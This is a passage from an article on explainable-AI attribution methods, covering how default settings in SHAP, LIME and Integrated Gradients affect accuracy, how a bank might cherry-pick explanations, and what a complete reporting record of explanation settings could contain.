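Some users almost certainly get misleading results without a warning. With Captum's default of 25 samples, Kernel SHAP gave meaningless attributions for some networks, and Captum's Integrated Gradients function returns the convergence delta only on request. The number of users affected is unknown.

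### Remedies and their costs

Müller and colleagues suggest that libraries could provide no default values or very large ones, though they concede that this would make the software harder to use. Removing a default can also lead users to adopt the value in a tutorial instead. Kernel SHAP already requires users to supply a background set, and 100 rows seems to have become the convention. SHAP's tutorials often use 100 rows, and *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), which explains models trained on gene data, uses 100 training patients.

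It would also go against what practitioners want. In the survey by Roy and colleagues, 40 per cent strongly agreed that simpler configuration would help, and 48 per cent strongly agreed that clearer guidance on best practices would. Requiring a value makes most sense for the baseline and the target output, because only the user knows which question the explanation should answer.

Larger default budgets take proportionally more computing time. Raising Kernel SHAP from 25 to 300 samples takes about twelve times as long, and raising Integrated Gradients from 50 to 200 steps takes four times as long. That is usually acceptable for one photograph but may not be for a million. Users who need faster results could still lower the number, and they would then know they were giving up accuracy for speed.

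Libraries could warn users when Integrated Gradients attributions fail a completeness check, which takes only two more calls to the network, compared with 50 gradient calculations at Captum's default. The threshold is hard to choose because users will learn to ignore a warning that appears too often. Errors can also cancel, so inaccurate attributions may pass the check, and it doesn't apply to methods without completeness, such as the plain gradient and Grad-CAM.

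*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, describes a more general check, in which users adjust a setting gradually until the explanations converge. Running Integrated Gradients with 50, 100 and 200 steps takes seven times as long as running only the default 50. The check works for budgets, such as the number of steps, but not for baselines, because there is no reason to expect explanations to converge as the baseline colour changes.

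Hwang and colleagues argue against presenting a single SHAP run as "the" explanation and recommend reporting the distribution over several runs. Each run took about 24 hours for their 9,000 credit predictions, so ten runs would take ten days. But a single run averages less than ten seconds per prediction, so a lender could do ten runs for one disputed decision in about a minute and a half. Hwang and colleagues leave for future work the question of how to explain the variation to people without technical training.

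A confidence interval covers only the source of variation that the researchers resampled. *High-volume cervical lymph node metastasis in papillary thyroid carcinoma* gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average importance of each variable in a cancer model. These come from resampling patients, so they don't show how the results would change with a different background set. *CLE-SH* (2024), a library that adds statistical tests and a written report to SHAP's output, makes the results easier to read, but a significance test on SHAP values can't detect an unsuitable background set.

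Saving the settings with the attributions takes almost no computing time and lets other people find problems. *o-MEGA* (2025), which searches automatically for good explanation settings, publishes part of its configuration file. For LIME, the file lists cosine and Euclidean distance, with kernel widths of 450 and 750. Cosine distance can't exceed 2, so when it is used with either width, every altered copy gets a weight of at least 0.99999 and the kernel has practically no effect. A reader can work this out from the file, but not from a statement that the researchers "used LIME".

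### When the explainer has an interest in the result

These remedies assume that whoever produces the explanation wants it to be accurate. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider a bank that has to explain a refused loan to a customer who may contest it. They argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, so several methods are plausible, each with several plausible settings. The bank chooses among them and has an incentive to pick an explanation the customer can't easily challenge. It can do this without falsifying anything, and an outsider can't prove that a different choice would have been more correct.

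Bordt and colleagues illustrate how much freedom the bank has:

- **Method.** For one person in an income dataset, SHAP gave a large attribution to the first of 12 features. DiCE, which looks for changes to the input that would alter the decision, ranked the ninth feature highest.
- **Background set.** In a constructed example with two population groups, using everyone instead of one group as the background set moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another.
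- **Model.** On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of predictions. Their SHAP explanations could differ even when the predictions matched.

These examples show what a bank could do, but they are not evidence that banks do it. Four methods, five background sets and two ways of filling in absent features give a bank 40 possible explanations for one decision. If the customer's postcode is among the top three features in 90 per cent of them, the bank still has four explanations that leave it out of the top three.

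A fixed default would reduce the 40 options to one only if the bank had to use it, and library defaults don't bind anyone. A bank that dislikes the result from one library can switch to another and truthfully report that it used default settings. In a dispute, an ordinary default therefore does more to hide the bank's choice than to limit it, because "default settings" sounds neutral.

A regulator could limit the bank's freedom by prescribing the settings before anyone sees the results. Bordt and colleagues accept that good defaults may exist in some cases, such as LIME's kernel width, but doubt that there are uniquely reasonable defaults for the model's design or the dataset's composition. For example, requiring the background set to include all applicants would determine whom the explanation compares the customer with. That is a policy decision, but a public rule would at least expose it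 to criticism. The bank could still choose among equally accurate models with different explanations.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly. They add that these tests may resemble explanation algorithms, provided the examiner designs and runs them. On this view, an examiner could still use SHAP with a background set chosen independently of the bank. A record of the bank's settings can't replace such tests, because it doesn't include the combinations the bank tried and discarded.

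### A reporting record

When everyone involved wants an accurate explanation, a complete record lets someone else repeat it. Some papers provide a nearly complete record. The thyroid cancer paper names the SHAP explainer, describes how absent features were handled and identifies the 150 patients in the background set, and its supplement gives seeds and software versions. *Predicting 12- and 24-month documented CKD progression from routine laboratory data*, a kidney disease study, states the SHAP version and stores a locked list of software packages. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* states the target output for each type of model, log-odds for logistic regression and a pre-softmax score for the neural network.

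The record should also say what each setting does, because the names can confuse even researchers. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* describes SHAP's `nsamples` as the number of data rows to explain. In Kernel SHAP, `nsamples` is actually the number of feature subsets the software evaluates for each row.

Settings in later steps matter too. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* passed its selected genes to another tool, which tests whether certain biological functions are overrepresented among them. By default, the tool compares the selection with the whole genome, but the study supplied the 22,835 genes it had measured. It reports that the default would have changed the figures substantially.

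The table shows what a complete record could look like for an image and for a loan application. The models and results are invented.

| Entry | Photograph | Loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Library and version | Captum 0.8.0, PyTorch 2.3 | SHAP 0.48.0, PyTorch 2.3 |
| Model and mode | ResNet-50, stored weights file, evaluation mode | Three-layer network, stored weights file, evaluation mode |
| Input | 224 by 224 pixels, ImageNet normalization | Ten standardized features |
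| Target output | Pre-softmax score for "golden retriever" | Probability of non-payment, after the softmax |
| Method variant | Integrated Gradients, multiplied by input minus baseline, Gauss-Legendre rule | Kernel SHAP, independent filling, no feature selection |
| Baseline | Black image, normalized like the input | 100 random training rows, with their row numbers |
| Budget and check | 200 steps; convergence delta of 0.02 for an output change of 11.3 | All 1,022 subsets; same top feature with 9 of 10 background sets |
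| Seed | None, because the method draws no random samples | 7, for drawing the background rows |
| Aggregation | Signed sum over the colour channels | None |
| Display | Red to green, centred on zero; Captum's 2 per cent clipping; scaled to this image, maximum 0.031 | Signed bar chart of all ten features, in percentage points |

A library could fill in many of these entries, because the function call already contains them. The user would have to add how they scaled the input, whether the network ends in a softmax, and why they chose the baseline.
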